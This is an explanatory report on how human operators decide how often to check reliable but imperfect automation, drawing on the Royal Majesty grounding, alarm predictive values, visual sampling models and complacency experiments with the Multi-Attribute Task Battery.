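# How people check automated systems that are reliable but not perfect

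## What do operators sample, and what does reliability mean?

In what researchers call supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. Pilots do this with autopilots, and control-room staff do it with power stations. Most of these machines are nearly always right, but none is perfect, so the person has to decide how often to check the machine's output against the evidence behind it.

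The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty shows what can happen when nobody checks an automated system. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard, and ran aground at 22:25 the next evening on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers on watch thought they were about 17 miles from there. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the position error to a cable.

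About 52 minutes after departure, the ship's GPS antenna became disconnected. The receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position and the ship's speed and heading. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as if they were satellite positions. It no longer corrected for wind and current, and an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off its track for the next 33 hours.

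Every hour the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master required. But the officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the autopilot's map. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which found the position from radio stations on land. It gave the right position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned on the way. The officer on the last watch testified that he did not normally check the GPS against it. The chief officer said that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the ship's position, which was probably more than ten miles off track by then. The investigators concluded that nobody deliberately cross-checked the receivers.

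In this research, raw data are the readings or evidence that the automation uses to produce its output and that a person can use to check it. Sampling means taking a reading from any source of information, by a glance, a click, a test or a request. The crew on the bridge of the Royal Majesty had several sources to sample besides the Loran-C. The echo sounder's depth readings took one button press to display, and a wider radar range would have shown Nantucket. Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and then blue and white water dead ahead.

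Several alarms might have made up for the missing checks, but none did. One compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS switched to dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, the two positions were essentially identical, so the alarm did not sound. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. The GPS receiver did give a warning, but it was a one-second series of chirps in a chart room behind the main console.

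According to the NTSB, the officers may have believed that they did not need a second source of position because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. In its manual, the autopilot's manufacturer described the navigator as an "overseer" and warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never went wrong.

### What there is to sample

Some automation, like the autopilot on the Royal Majesty, runs a process. Its supervisor can sample the state of the process (position, speed, depth, fuel) and the state of the automation, such as its current mode and the sensors that feed it. Sampling continues for as long as the process does, so the supervisor has to decide how often to look. The source of a reading also matters, because a reading that shares its inputs with the automation cannot reveal an error in those inputs, however often someone takes it.

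An alarm system only sorts the state of a process into normal or critical, so the operator gets either a signal or silence. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that for some alarms, such as a remote smoke detector or a cockpit icing alert, the operator has no other information to consult. Where raw data are available, the operator can act on an alarm, ignore it, or check the data before deciding. Checking usually takes time away from other work. The operator can also check while the alarm is silent, which is the only way to catch an event it has missed.

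Other automation offers a diagnosis or advice, such as which valve has failed or which disease a patient probably has. Operators sample pieces of evidence for and against that conclusion, and must decide how many to look at before accepting it. Checking an output against raw data before acting on it is called verification, or cross-checking. An AI model's answer to a question is advice in this sense, and the raw data may be the documents, code or calculations behind it. An AI agent left to carry out a long task is more like an autopilot.

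### One system, several reliabilities

In ordinary speech, a system's reliability is the share of cases that it handles correctly. For an alarm that single figure hides a good deal, because an alarm can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can sound for a real event (a hit) or fail to sound for one (a miss). When there is no event, it can sound anyway (a false alarm) or stay silent (a correct rejection). Two rates describe how well the device separates events from non-events:

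Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

False alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

Neither rate answers the question facing someone who has just heard an alarm, which is how likely this one is to be real. The positive predictive value answers it. The negative predictive value does the same for silence:

Positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Negative predictive value = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

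Suppose an alarm has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and that it covers 1,000 cases, of which 1% are real events. On average the cases divide like this:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 9.5 hits | 0.5 misses | 10 |
| No event | 49.5 false alarms | 940.5 correct rejections | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 9.5/59, or about 0.16, so an operator who answers every alarm will respond about six times for each real event. The negative predictive value is 940.5/941, which is above 0.999, so an operator who assumes that silence means no event will be wrong about once in 1,900 silent cases. The system is right in 95% of all cases. These figures all describe the same device, so a manufacturer and an operator could quote different ones and both be correct. Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide when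 events are rare. An unplugged alarm would be right in 99% of cases, because it would stay silent through all 990 non-events.

The low positive value comes mostly from the base rate, the share of cases that are real events. If *p* is the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

Positive predictive value = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

With the same device and a base rate of 30%, the positive predictive value rises to 0.89 and the negative predictive value falls to 0.98. At a base rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be real. So if the same equipment is moved from a test bench, where faults are common, to a plant, where they are rare, most of its alarms can become false.

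Manzey and colleagues used this dependence to produce alarms with positive predictive values from 0.1 to 0.9, by changing how common critical events were. As the positive predictive value rose, the negative predictive value fell from 0.98 to 0.41. They also argue that operators can learn the predictive values more or less accurately from experience, but not the hit rate and false alarm rate. This seems plausible, because an operator who finds out how each alarm turned out can keep a rough count of the false ones, whereas estimating a hit rate requires knowing about the events that the alarm missed.

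Other studies define reliability differently. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) defines it as the percentage of malfunctions that the automation detects, or its hit rate. A system that is "70% reliable" by that definition fails only by missing malfunctions. In another study, the same figure might mean that 30% of the system's alarms are false. An operator would have good reason to check the two systems at different moments.

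### Words for depending on a machine

Alarm researchers split dependence into compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is taking no action while it is silent. Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and built on it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In principle, compliance should track the alarm's positive predictive value, and reliance should track its negative predictive value. An operator of the alarm in the worked example would therefore have strong reason to rely on its silence, but much less reason to act without checking when it sounds.

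"Overreliance" has a broader meaning that isn't specific to silence. It means depending on automation more than its reliability and the time and effort of checking justify. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley call this misuse of automation and say it can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The NTSB put the watch officers' overreliance first among the probable causes of the grounding.

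Complacency is a narrower and more disputed term. In this report, it means sampling an automated task less often than a stated optimal standard requires. To call an operator complacent, a researcher has to state the optimal rate and show that the operator fell below it. Many studies do neither and infer complacency from missed failures alone. Researchers have long disputed whether the operators in these studies were negligent or were sensibly attending to other things.

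Automation bias is using an automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) describes two kinds of error that result: omission errors, in which people fail to act because the automation didn't prompt them, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong prompt or wrong advice. The Royal Majesty's officers made something like both. Their omission was failing to question the GPS while the position alarm was silent. When the chief officer saw a radar target where the electronic map placed the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes, he accepted it as that buoy without confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. The next officer never saw the second buoy but told the master that he had, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

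### Three ways to measure sampling

Researchers cannot observe attention directly, so they record one of three things instead. The Royal Majesty is a useful case for comparing what each would have detected.

Gaze is the most direct measure of sampling. An eye tracker records where a person looks, when and for how long, so it can measure how often they sample even in a session where nothing goes wrong, but it cannot show what they took in. From the moment the GPS lost its satellites, the receiver's small screen showed "DR" and "SOL", which mark dead reckoning and the lack of a valid satellite position. The officers knew what these letters meant. They read coordinates off that screen every hour, so an eye tracker would have recorded regular looks at the right instrument, yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

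Experiments can record information requests by hiding the raw data until the participant clicks to see them or runs a test. Each request is deliberate and timed, and the log also shows which items the participant never opened. In a version by Manzey and colleagues, participants could check an alarm against raw data, but checking took time away from another task. Because clicking takes more effort than glancing, people may sample less than they would with everything in view. A request also doesn't prove that the participant understood the information. On the Royal Majesty, such a log would have shown many readings of the GPS and far fewer of the Loran-C, which comes closest to describing what went wrong.

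The third measure is the share of the automation's failures that the person detects. It is easy to collect, and it is the outcome that matters for safety. But it is weak evidence about sampling, because a person who misses a failure may not have looked, may have looked at the wrong moment, or may have looked without recognising the problem. Suppose a gauge shows a fault for 10 seconds and a person glances at it every 20 seconds. That person will miss half of the faults even when looking as often as planned, and whether the plan was good depends on what else needed attention. Detection scores are also noisy when failures are rare, since each participant meets only a few.

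### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from experiments with one program, written at NASA and described in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992). It puts several simplified flight tasks on one screen, and participants need not be pilots. In the tracking task, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, two tanks drain steadily, and the participant switches eight pumps on and off to hold each tank at 2,500 units. Individual pumps fail from time to time. In the communications task, the participant listens to radio messages, picks out those addressed to the call sign NGT504, and changes a radio frequency as instructed.

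The monitoring task matters most for research on sampling. It uses two warning lights and four gauges with moving pointers. Normally, each pointer stays within one unit of the centre. A fault shifts it up or down, and the participant has to notice and press the matching key. If the participant doesn't respond, the fault disappears after a set time. A yellow bar lights up when the participant catches a fault, but nothing indicates a missed one.

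The experimenter can automate some of these tasks. In Parasuraman and colleagues' setup, participants tracked the target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. Participants also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine sometimes missed. Miller, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) built a similar mode into the Air Force's edition, described in *An Updated Version of the U.S. Air Force Multi-Attribute Task Battery*. In that mode, one of the lights comes on when the automation detects a gauge fault, and an automation failure is a gauge fault that it misses. The battery is still in use, and Vogl and colleagues (2024) describe a US Army version with the same four tasks.

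The design gives sampling a realistic trade-off, because participants have to look away from the joystick and the fuel to check the gauges. The failure rate is less realistic. Participants in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues worked in 30-minute sessions, and an experimenter has to fit enough failures to analyse into that time. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS had worked well for years before the failure that put the ship aground.

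## How often should an operator check what automation is watching?

A person watching several instruments can read only one at a time, so each look at one takes time from the others. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders worked out how often to look at each one, using the sampling theorem from communications engineering. If a signal contains no frequency above some limit *W*, called its bandwidth, then 2*W* readings a second are enough to reconstruct it completely. At a lower rate, some of its swings fall between readings and are missed. Senders proposed that, for the same reason, someone tracking a moving pointer should look at it at least 2*W* times a second. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 hertz (cycles per second) needs a look every second, and one with a bandwidth of 0.05 hertz every ten seconds.

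### Senders's dials

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe how Senders tested the idea. Five undergraduates watched four dials with randomly moving pointers and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The bandwidths ran from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz. The students did this for an hour a day over 30 days, and Senders analysed three minutes of film of their eyes from each hour. Looks per second rose with bandwidth in nearly a straight line:

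Looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44*W*

The slope is a little above the 2 that Senders had predicted. In later experiments, five high-school students watched six dials, with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 hertz, after at least ten hours of training. The relation was again almost perfectly linear, but much flatter:

Looks per second = 0.18 + 0.61*W*

By this line, the students looked at the slowest dial about 0.2 times a second, more than three times as often as the theorem requires, and at the fastest about 0.47 times a second, half as often as it requires. The six dials needed no more looks in total than the four, because the bandwidths add up to 1.2 hertz in both experiments. Senders suspected that the students forgot where the slow pointers had been and went back to refresh their memory, which left fewer looks for the fast ones. Another possibility is that the students read a pointer's speed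 as well as its position, since an observer who gets both from one look needs only *W* looks a second. But that should have helped with four dials as much as with six, so it can't explain why the slopes differ.

For decades, this influential work rested on a handful of students. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and an eye tracker that recorded gaze 2,000 times a second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of dials with Senders's six bandwidths and pressed the space bar at every threshold crossing. The slope was about 0.60 and the intercept about 0.20, very close to Senders's line. But the slope varied greatly with the arrangement of the dials. It was 1.00 with the fastest pointers in the middle of the display, 0.44 in the layout that demanded the most eye movement, and 0.38 in one that demanded an intermediate amount.

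The new experiment recorded the pointers and the eyes together, which also showed that people do not look at fixed intervals. Students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers, whichever way the pointers were going, and they looked at a usually slow pointer that happened to be moving quickly about as often as at a usually fast one. So the straight line relating looks to bandwidth is an average over many decisions, each based on what a pointer is doing at the time.

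In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (1980), the psychologist Neville Moray inferred from Senders's results that long practice gives people an unconscious statistical model of each dial, which then directs their eyes. He noted that beginners may just go round the dials clockwise. But the students in the replication had practised for only 20 seconds on a single dial, and their slope was already 0.61 in the first video. It rose only to 0.68 by the seventh. Eisma and colleagues think the students noticed movement in peripheral vision and looked towards it. If so, the dial experiments may apply less well to automation when the raw data are on another screen or behind a click, because the operator can't see that movement and has to go by expectation.

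Looking often did not guarantee detection either. The students responded to only about half of the crossings within half a second. On the slowest dial, which they looked at far more often than the theorem requires, they caught 31%, compared with at least 47% on each of the others.

### What a look costs and what it is worth

The 2*W* rule depends only on bandwidth. It has no term for how much an instrument matters, how much time or effort a look takes, or how often the automation fails. In 1950, Paul Fitts and his colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings, and they took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots may just have been looking at the instruments that moved fastest. Nobody could check this, because Fitts had not recorded what the instruments showed.

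Jaime Carbonell's 1966 queueing model explicitly included the importance of each instrument. The operator attends to instruments one at a time, as a clerk serves customers in a queue, so looking at one delays looking at the others. The risk of leaving an instrument unread is the harm that would result if it went past a limit, multiplied by the probability that it will, which grows with the time since the last look. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk, which resets its risk to zero. An important gauge can therefore be the next one to check even if it moves slowly. Carbonell and Senders later tested the model with some success, but according to Eisma and colleagues it has received little attention since.

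Thomas Sheridan asked in 1970 how long a supervisor should wait before paying for another look. As Moray explains the argument, a reading is most useful at the moment of taking it. Later it becomes a poorer guide to the current state, and eventually it is no better than knowing the variable's long-run average. Waiting has an advantage too, because it spreads the cost of a look over more time. If *V*(*T*) is what a reading is still worth after time *T*, and *C* is the cost of a look, the supervisor should look again when

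*V*(*T*) − *C*/*T*

reaches its maximum. For many common processes this difference first rises and then falls, so there is a definite best moment.

Checking a source may take money, effort or a communication charge. When an operator has several sources to watch, Moray also counts against each check the probability that another source will need a look at the same time. A display that is slow to read makes this more likely. In eye-movement data that Moray and a colleague collected from radar operators, people looking at the main aircraft symbols had less than a 1% chance of turning to a dense, poorly legible information board in the next second. Once they were reading the board, they had a 69% chance of still reading it a second later. While reading it, they could not see changes elsewhere on the display.

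In tests of Sheridan's model, people fell short of the optimum because they used too little of the available information to predict what would come next. Moray was more surprised that they came close at all, given how much they would have to know about each source. He expected rare events to cause the most trouble. An operator might overestimate their frequency and look too often, but he thought it more dangerous that the operator might stop checking a source altogether after many looks had turned up nothing.

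In 2003, Christopher Wickens and his colleagues brought these influences together in a model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Its usual form is a weighted sum:

*P*(look) = *s*·*S* − *ef*·*EF* + *ex*·*EX* + *v*·*V*

The capital letters describe a source of information: how much it stands out (*S*), how far the eyes or head must move to reach it (*EF*), how often something happens there (*EX*) and how much that matters (*V*). The small letters are the weights of these four influences. Although the sum is written as *P*, it is a score for comparing sources, and a modeller has to rescale it to get a probability.

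Salience helps describe where people look, but a source doesn't deserve more attention merely because it is bright. Effort influences behaviour and is also a real drawback of checking, of the kind Sheridan had in mind. The automation's reliability affects the score mainly through expectancy. An operator who has rarely seen the automation fail will expect to learn little from checking it, so the score falls unless the value term is high enough to compensate. The "DR" on the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver was low in salience and expectancy, and high only in value.

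The model has wide experimental support, though its terms are hard to separate. Eisma and colleagues note that a dial with a high bandwidth also moves faster, which makes it more salient, and that people may also assume it is more important. Fleetwood, in a 2005 doctoral thesis, varied several of these influences directly in three experiments with five participants each. How long people looked depended on the points at stake, whether a dial flashed, and the delay before a new dial appeared.

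### Two rules for checking

A pair of simplified rules can show how much the reliability of the automation ought to matter. Both are illustrations with invented numbers.

The first is for automation that runs continuously. Suppose that each look costs *k*, that failures arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per minute, and that a failure persists until the operator looks. Each minute in which it goes undetected costs *c*. If the operator looks every *T* minutes, looking costs *k*/*T* per minute. A failure begins, on average, halfway between two looks, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes and costs *cT*/2. Since *λ* failures arrive per minute,

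Cost per minute = *k*/*T* + *λcT*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*k*/*T*² + *λc*/2, equals zero, which gives

Best interval = √(2*k*/*λc*)

With *k* = 1, *c* = 2 and *λ* = 0.01 (one failure every 100 minutes), the best interval is √100, or 10 minutes. If the automation improves until *λ* = 0.0001 (about one failure per week of continuous running), the best interval is √10,000, or 100 minutes. Failures are now a hundred times rarer, but the operator should still check a tenth as often as before, because each failure still does as much harm per minute.

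An operator who followed the rule would take longer to notice each failure of the better machine, 50 minutes on average instead of 5, but the total cost would fall from 0.20 to 0.02 per minute. If the operator kept looking every 10 minutes, the cost would be about 0.10 per minute, almost all of it from looks that found nothing. Looking half or twice as often as the optimum raises the cost by only 25%, so even if a researcher finds that an operator looks too seldom, the harm may be small.

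The second rule is for a single output, such as a diagnosis or a piece of advice. Let *p* be the chance that it is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *L* the loss that the operator would avoid by finding it. Verification is worthwhile when

*p* · *d* · *L* > *k*

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an undetected error wastes 100 minutes. The operator should then check whenever the chance of an error is above 2.5%. If those three figures stay fixed, making the automation more reliable doesn't change the best policy until the chance of an error falls below 2.5%, when it switches from checking every output to checking none.

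This rule should use the chance that the current output is wrong. For the alarm described earlier, with its hit rate of 95% and base rate of 1%, a sounding alarm is wrong 84% of the time. If a check finds 80% of errors, verifying an alarm is worthwhile when an unnecessary response would cost more than about 1.5 times as much as the check. When the alarm is silent, it is wrong only about once in 1,900 cases. Checking during silence is therefore worthwhile only if a missed event would cost more than about 2,350 times as much as a check, as some events do.

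The term *d* is easy to forget. The Royal Majesty's crew plotted the ship's position every hour, but they used the GPS receiver's own coordinates, so the plots had a *d* of practically zero as a check on the GPS. Under the rule, such a check is not worth any time, however large the possible loss. Comparing the GPS position with the Loran-C position would have had a high *d* once the two had drifted well apart.

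### Does a missed failure show that someone was complacent?

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missed failures don't prove an operator is complacent, because even one who samples perfectly will miss some. Nobody can demonstrate complacency, they said, without first specifying the best possible behaviour. They were objecting to Parasuraman and colleagues, among others, who had found that people miss more failures when automation is consistently reliable and had concluded that these people were complacent. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) agreed with Moray and Inagaki that complacency "implies under-sampling, not missed signals".

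In an example given with the first of the two rules, an experimenter counts a failure as detected only if the operator finds it within 10 minutes. An operator who checks a less reliable machine every 10 minutes scores 100%, while one who checks a more reliable machine every 100 minutes scores 10%. The experimenter would call the second operator complacent, even though both check exactly as often as they should, given the effort of checking and the harm from delay.

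Moray later distinguished complacent operators from eutactic operators, who sample at the optimal rate, and sceptical operators, who sample more often than that. Detection scores can mislead about sceptical operators too. Someone who constantly checks a reliable system may catch every failure and look like the best operator in the group, but do worse overall because their other tasks suffer.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey responded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They kept the concept of complacency but agreed that it means monitoring below some standard, and added that the shortfall should visibly affect performance, for example through a missed malfunction. In their account, people shift attention from the automated task to manual tasks that compete with it. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not stop it. To meet the demand for a standard,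 they pointed to some experiments, such as a space-station simulation in which people verify an automated diagnosis, where a researcher can list every reading that full verification requires and count the ones a participant skipped.

Measuring the sampling itself is a good answer to the complaint that researchers infer complacency from missed failures. It doesn't settle whether operators should be expected to verify everything when each check takes time from something else. The point about practice is less conclusive, because even an operator who had learned the best checking interval would still miss some failures, however experienced they became. Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore still applies to any study that reports missed failures without reporting what operators would have given up to check more often.

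### A standard that does not change with reliability

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to find the missing optimum for how often to check the automation in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Their version used three of the battery's tasks. Participants had to keep the aircraft inside a rectangle (tracking), manage fuel, and monitor four gauges whose malfunctions an automated system was supposed to correct. They defined reliability as the percentage of gauge malfunctions that the automation corrected. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, so automation that was 87.5% reliable left 2 for the participant to catch, and automation that was 56.25% reliable left 7. Any malfunction that the participant did not catch within 10 seconds disappeared and counted as a miss.

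In the model, a person can look at only one task at a time. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that an inexperienced participant needs one second for each look. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the looks per second at the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel task, then *x* + *y* + *z* cannot exceed 1.

Each task then has an error score between 0 and 1 that falls as the person looks at the task more often. For the gauges, the score is the share of the automation's failures that the person misses. For tracking, it is the share of time that the aircraft spends outside the rectangle, and for fuel, the share of time that the level is outside its limits. To find out how quickly each score falls, Bagheri and Jamieson had people look at one task at a fixed rate, paced by a metronome, and measured how well they did. They fitted a smooth curve to the results for each task, added the three scores, and looked for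 the combination of rates with the lowest total. They weighted the scores equally because they had told participants that the tasks were equally important.

The best strategy was almost identical at both levels of reliability. About 23% of looks should go to the gauges (one about every 4.3 seconds), 65% to the tracking task (one every 1.5 seconds) and 12% to fuel (one every 8.5 seconds). At that rate a person could catch nearly all the malfunctions without any automation, so Bagheri and Jamieson questioned whether the task needed automating.

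Bagheri and Jamieson applied this standard to gaze recordings from one of their earlier experiments. People with consistently reliable automation looked at the gauges too rarely at first, but by the eighth of twelve blocks they were sampling about as well as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which other researchers had expected to grow with exposure to reliable automation. Most of the other participants also missed the optimum, mainly because they looked at the fuel too much and the tracking task too little.

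The model's makers acknowledge its limits. It assumes that people look at regular intervals, although it would make sense to check a fuel tank more often as it approached its limit. It also leaves out the extra looks that people take after adjusting something. The measurements behind it came from only five people for tracking and three for fuel. Because participants must sometimes look down at the keyboard, Bagheri and Jamieson offer the optimum as a reference point that nobody could quite reach.

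### Why the two standards disagree

Under the square-root rule, the operator should look less often as failures become rarer. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, how often the operator should look doesn't change even when failures are more than three times as common. The 10-second window is a likely reason for the difference, since the rule assumes that a failure lasts until the operator finds it.

To test this, keep the fixed charge *k* for each look but let every failure disappear after *w* minutes, and let each miss cost a fixed amount *M*. An operator who looks every *T* minutes, with *T* longer than *w*, catches a share *w*/*T* of the failures, so

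Cost per minute = *k*/*T* + *λM*(1 − *w*/*T*) = *λM* + (*k* − *λMw*)/*T*

The best policy now depends on whether *k* is smaller or larger than *λMw*. If *k* is smaller, each extra look saves more than *k* until the interval has shrunk to *w*. At that point the operator catches every failure, and further looks add nothing. If *k* is larger, every look saves less than *k*, so the best policy is never to look.

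With Bagheri and Jamieson's figures, looking every 10 seconds means 60 looks in a ten-minute block, which catch 7 failures at the lower reliability and 2 at the higher. If a look does less than 1/30 as much harm as a missed failure, the operator should look every 10 seconds in both cases. If it does more than that but less than about 1/9 as much, the operator should look every 10 seconds at the lower reliability and never at the higher. In practice, the switch from looking every 10 seconds to never looking would be less abrupt, because people aren't perfectly regular and the harm from neglecting other tasks builds up gradually. But a short window can explain only why the best interval stays the same over a range of reliabilities, not why it would stay the same at every reliability.

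The model scores the gauges by the *share* of failures that a person misses, so missing both failures in a block at 87.5% reliability counts as much as missing all seven at 56.25%. A single miss therefore counts three and a half times as much with the more reliable automation. The penalty for missing a failure rises in exact proportion to the failure's rarity, so the failure rate cancels out. It also cancels out in the square-root rule if *c* rises from 2 to 200 as *λ* falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, which makes the best interval 10 minutes in both cases.

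Combining the two assumptions gives four possibilities:

| | Failures persist until seen | Failures disappear after a short window |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure, or each minute of delay, has a fixed cost | The interval grows as failures become rarer | The interval equals the window, until looking stops being worthwhile |
| Only the share missed, or the average delay, counts | The interval is the same at every failure rate | The interval is the same at every failure rate |

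Bagheri and Jamieson's model belongs in the bottom right cell. They explain that failures come at random, so a given rate of looking catches the same share of them whether there are two failures or seven. That is correct, but it doesn't show that catching that share is worth the same effort in both cases. They recognise that participants do more "looking for nothing" when the automation is more reliable, but the model counts this only as time lost from the other two tasks.

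Giving rare failures more weight would be reasonable if they were also more dangerous, but a gauge fault in the task battery is the same fault at either reliability. A participant who looks at the gauges less when the automation is more reliable falls short of Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum, though they could be eutactic if every missed fault matters equally. The participants knew that the three tasks were equally important, but that doesn't establish how much a single missed fault mattered.

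## Do operators look less when automation is more reliable?

In most experiments where each person works with one system and has other tasks to do, operators look less at the automation when it is more reliable. The change takes time to appear, and it did not appear in one large experiment where people watched several systems at once.

### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman and colleagues tested 40 people on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in two experiments with four 30-minute sessions. In the main comparison, the automation monitored the gauges for malfunctions. It detected 87.5% of them throughout for some participants and 56.25% throughout for others. For the rest, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

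The groups' detection rates began to differ after about 20 minutes. People whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied detected 82%. The difference between the two constant levels was small and not statistically significant. So people with automation that missed seven malfunctions in every block detected a much smaller share of them than people with automation that missed seven in one block and two in the next, even though the first group had more failures to learn from.

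That result counts against the idea that people simply match their checking to how often the automation fails. Perhaps a change in reliability reminds them that the automation needs watching, while steady performance, good or bad, lets them settle into a routine. But the experiment measured only detection, so it can't show whether the groups with constant reliability looked less often or just at worse moments.

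When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, whether reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to look at the joystick task and the fuel tanks.

May and colleagues, also in 1993, did find that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people who monitored the gauges with no automation. As in most of these experiments, participants with less reliable automation also had more failures to catch, so they might have scored better because they looked more often or because they had more practice at recognising a failure.

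Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 design, adding an eye tracker and trust ratings, and compared the gaze recordings with their sampling model. The group with constant, highly reliable automation looked at the gauges too rarely at first, but often enough by the eighth ten-minute block. That is well past the point at which Parasuraman and colleagues first saw detection get worse.

### Four alarm systems compared with manual work

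A study needs more than two levels of reliability to show whether people adjust gradually or simply decide whether to trust a system. In *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) compared four levels of reliability with manual work. They gave the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks to 65 students, split into five groups of 13. As in Bagheri and Jamieson's version of the battery, every ten-minute block had 16 gauge malfunctions, each lasting at most ten seconds.

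One group monitored the gauges without help. The other four had an alarm system that showed a red alert when it detected a malfunction. Depending on the group, the system detected 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of malfunctions. None of the systems gave false alarms. The alert did not show which gauge was faulty, so the student still had to find it and press the right key.

The students practiced the three tasks for ten minutes and then worked for three blocks. They knew that the tasks were equally important and that the alarm was imperfect, but not how often it failed.

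In the two groups with the most reliable alarms, students spent a fairly small share of their looking time on the gauges, and that share stayed steady across the blocks. It was also steady in the 75% group, but somewhat higher. In the 68.75% group, whose alarm caught 11 of every 16 malfunctions, the share rose from block to block, much as it did among the students with no alarm, and most of the extra time came from the tracking task. By the end, that alarm did little or nothing to reduce how much the students looked at the gauges.

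The alarms never sounded falsely, so students had reason to doubt them only when no alert was showing. The groups differed mainly in these periods, which accounted for all of the growth in the 68.75% group's attention to the gauges. While an alert was showing, students in every group looked at the gauges more, since they had to find the fault, and this share fell with practice whatever the alarm's reliability. The exception was attention to the tracking task during alerts, which rose over the session among students with the two better alarms and fell slightly among those with the two worse alarms.

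These results give the share of *time* people spent looking at the gauges, not how often they looked. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), also gives the share of *fixations*, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. The gauges received about 30% of fixations in the first block and 34% in the third, with no significant difference between groups. So students with poor alarms may have looked at the gauges about as often as the others, but for longer each time. With only 13 students in a group, though, a modest difference in frequency could have gone undetected.

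### Catching less but missing less

The 2012 paper also reports the share of the alarm's misses that the students caught on their own. The table shows this next to the joint result, which is the share of all malfunctions that student and alarm caught together. Tracking error is the average distance from the target, so lower is better.

| Alarm reliability | Malfunctions left to the student per block | Share of those caught | Joint detection | Tracking error, first block | Tracking error, third block |
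|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 16 | 73.2% | 73.2% | 131.8 | 124.6 |
| 68.75% | 5 | 74.9% | 90.7% | 117.6 | 126.9 |
| 75% | 4 | 70.5% | 92.5% | 136.1 | 126.8 |
| 87.5% | 2 | 57.7% | 93.3% | 144.6 | 127.6 |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51.3% | 95.8% | 137.8 | 129.6 |

In the third column, students seem to do worse as their alarms improve, a pattern other researchers have called complacency. The fourth column shows the opposite trend, because a better alarm leaves fewer malfunctions for students to miss.

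Neither trend among the four alarm groups was statistically significant, although each group did significantly better than the students without an alarm. In the third column, the fall from 75% to 51% is large, but it was not significant because the 51% is based on very few events. Each student with the best alarm faced three unannounced malfunctions over the whole session, or 39 for the group, so a rate of 51.3% means that they caught 20. The group with the worst alarm faced 195 and caught 146.

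The students with the worst alarm caught unannounced malfunctions at almost the same rate as the manual group caught all of theirs. The two groups' gaze data were also similar. May and colleagues, by contrast, found that people with unreliable automation did worse than people with none. One possible reason for the difference is that students in the Berlin experiment had regular practice at spotting faults, because the alarm sent them back to the gauges 11 times per block and they had to deal with the fault themselves.

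The lower detection rate had only a small effect on the number of malfunctions caught. If students with the best alarm had caught 75% of the malfunctions it missed instead of 51%, each would have caught about 0.7 more of the 48 malfunctions in half an hour. That loss might be worth accepting if it let them do something else better.

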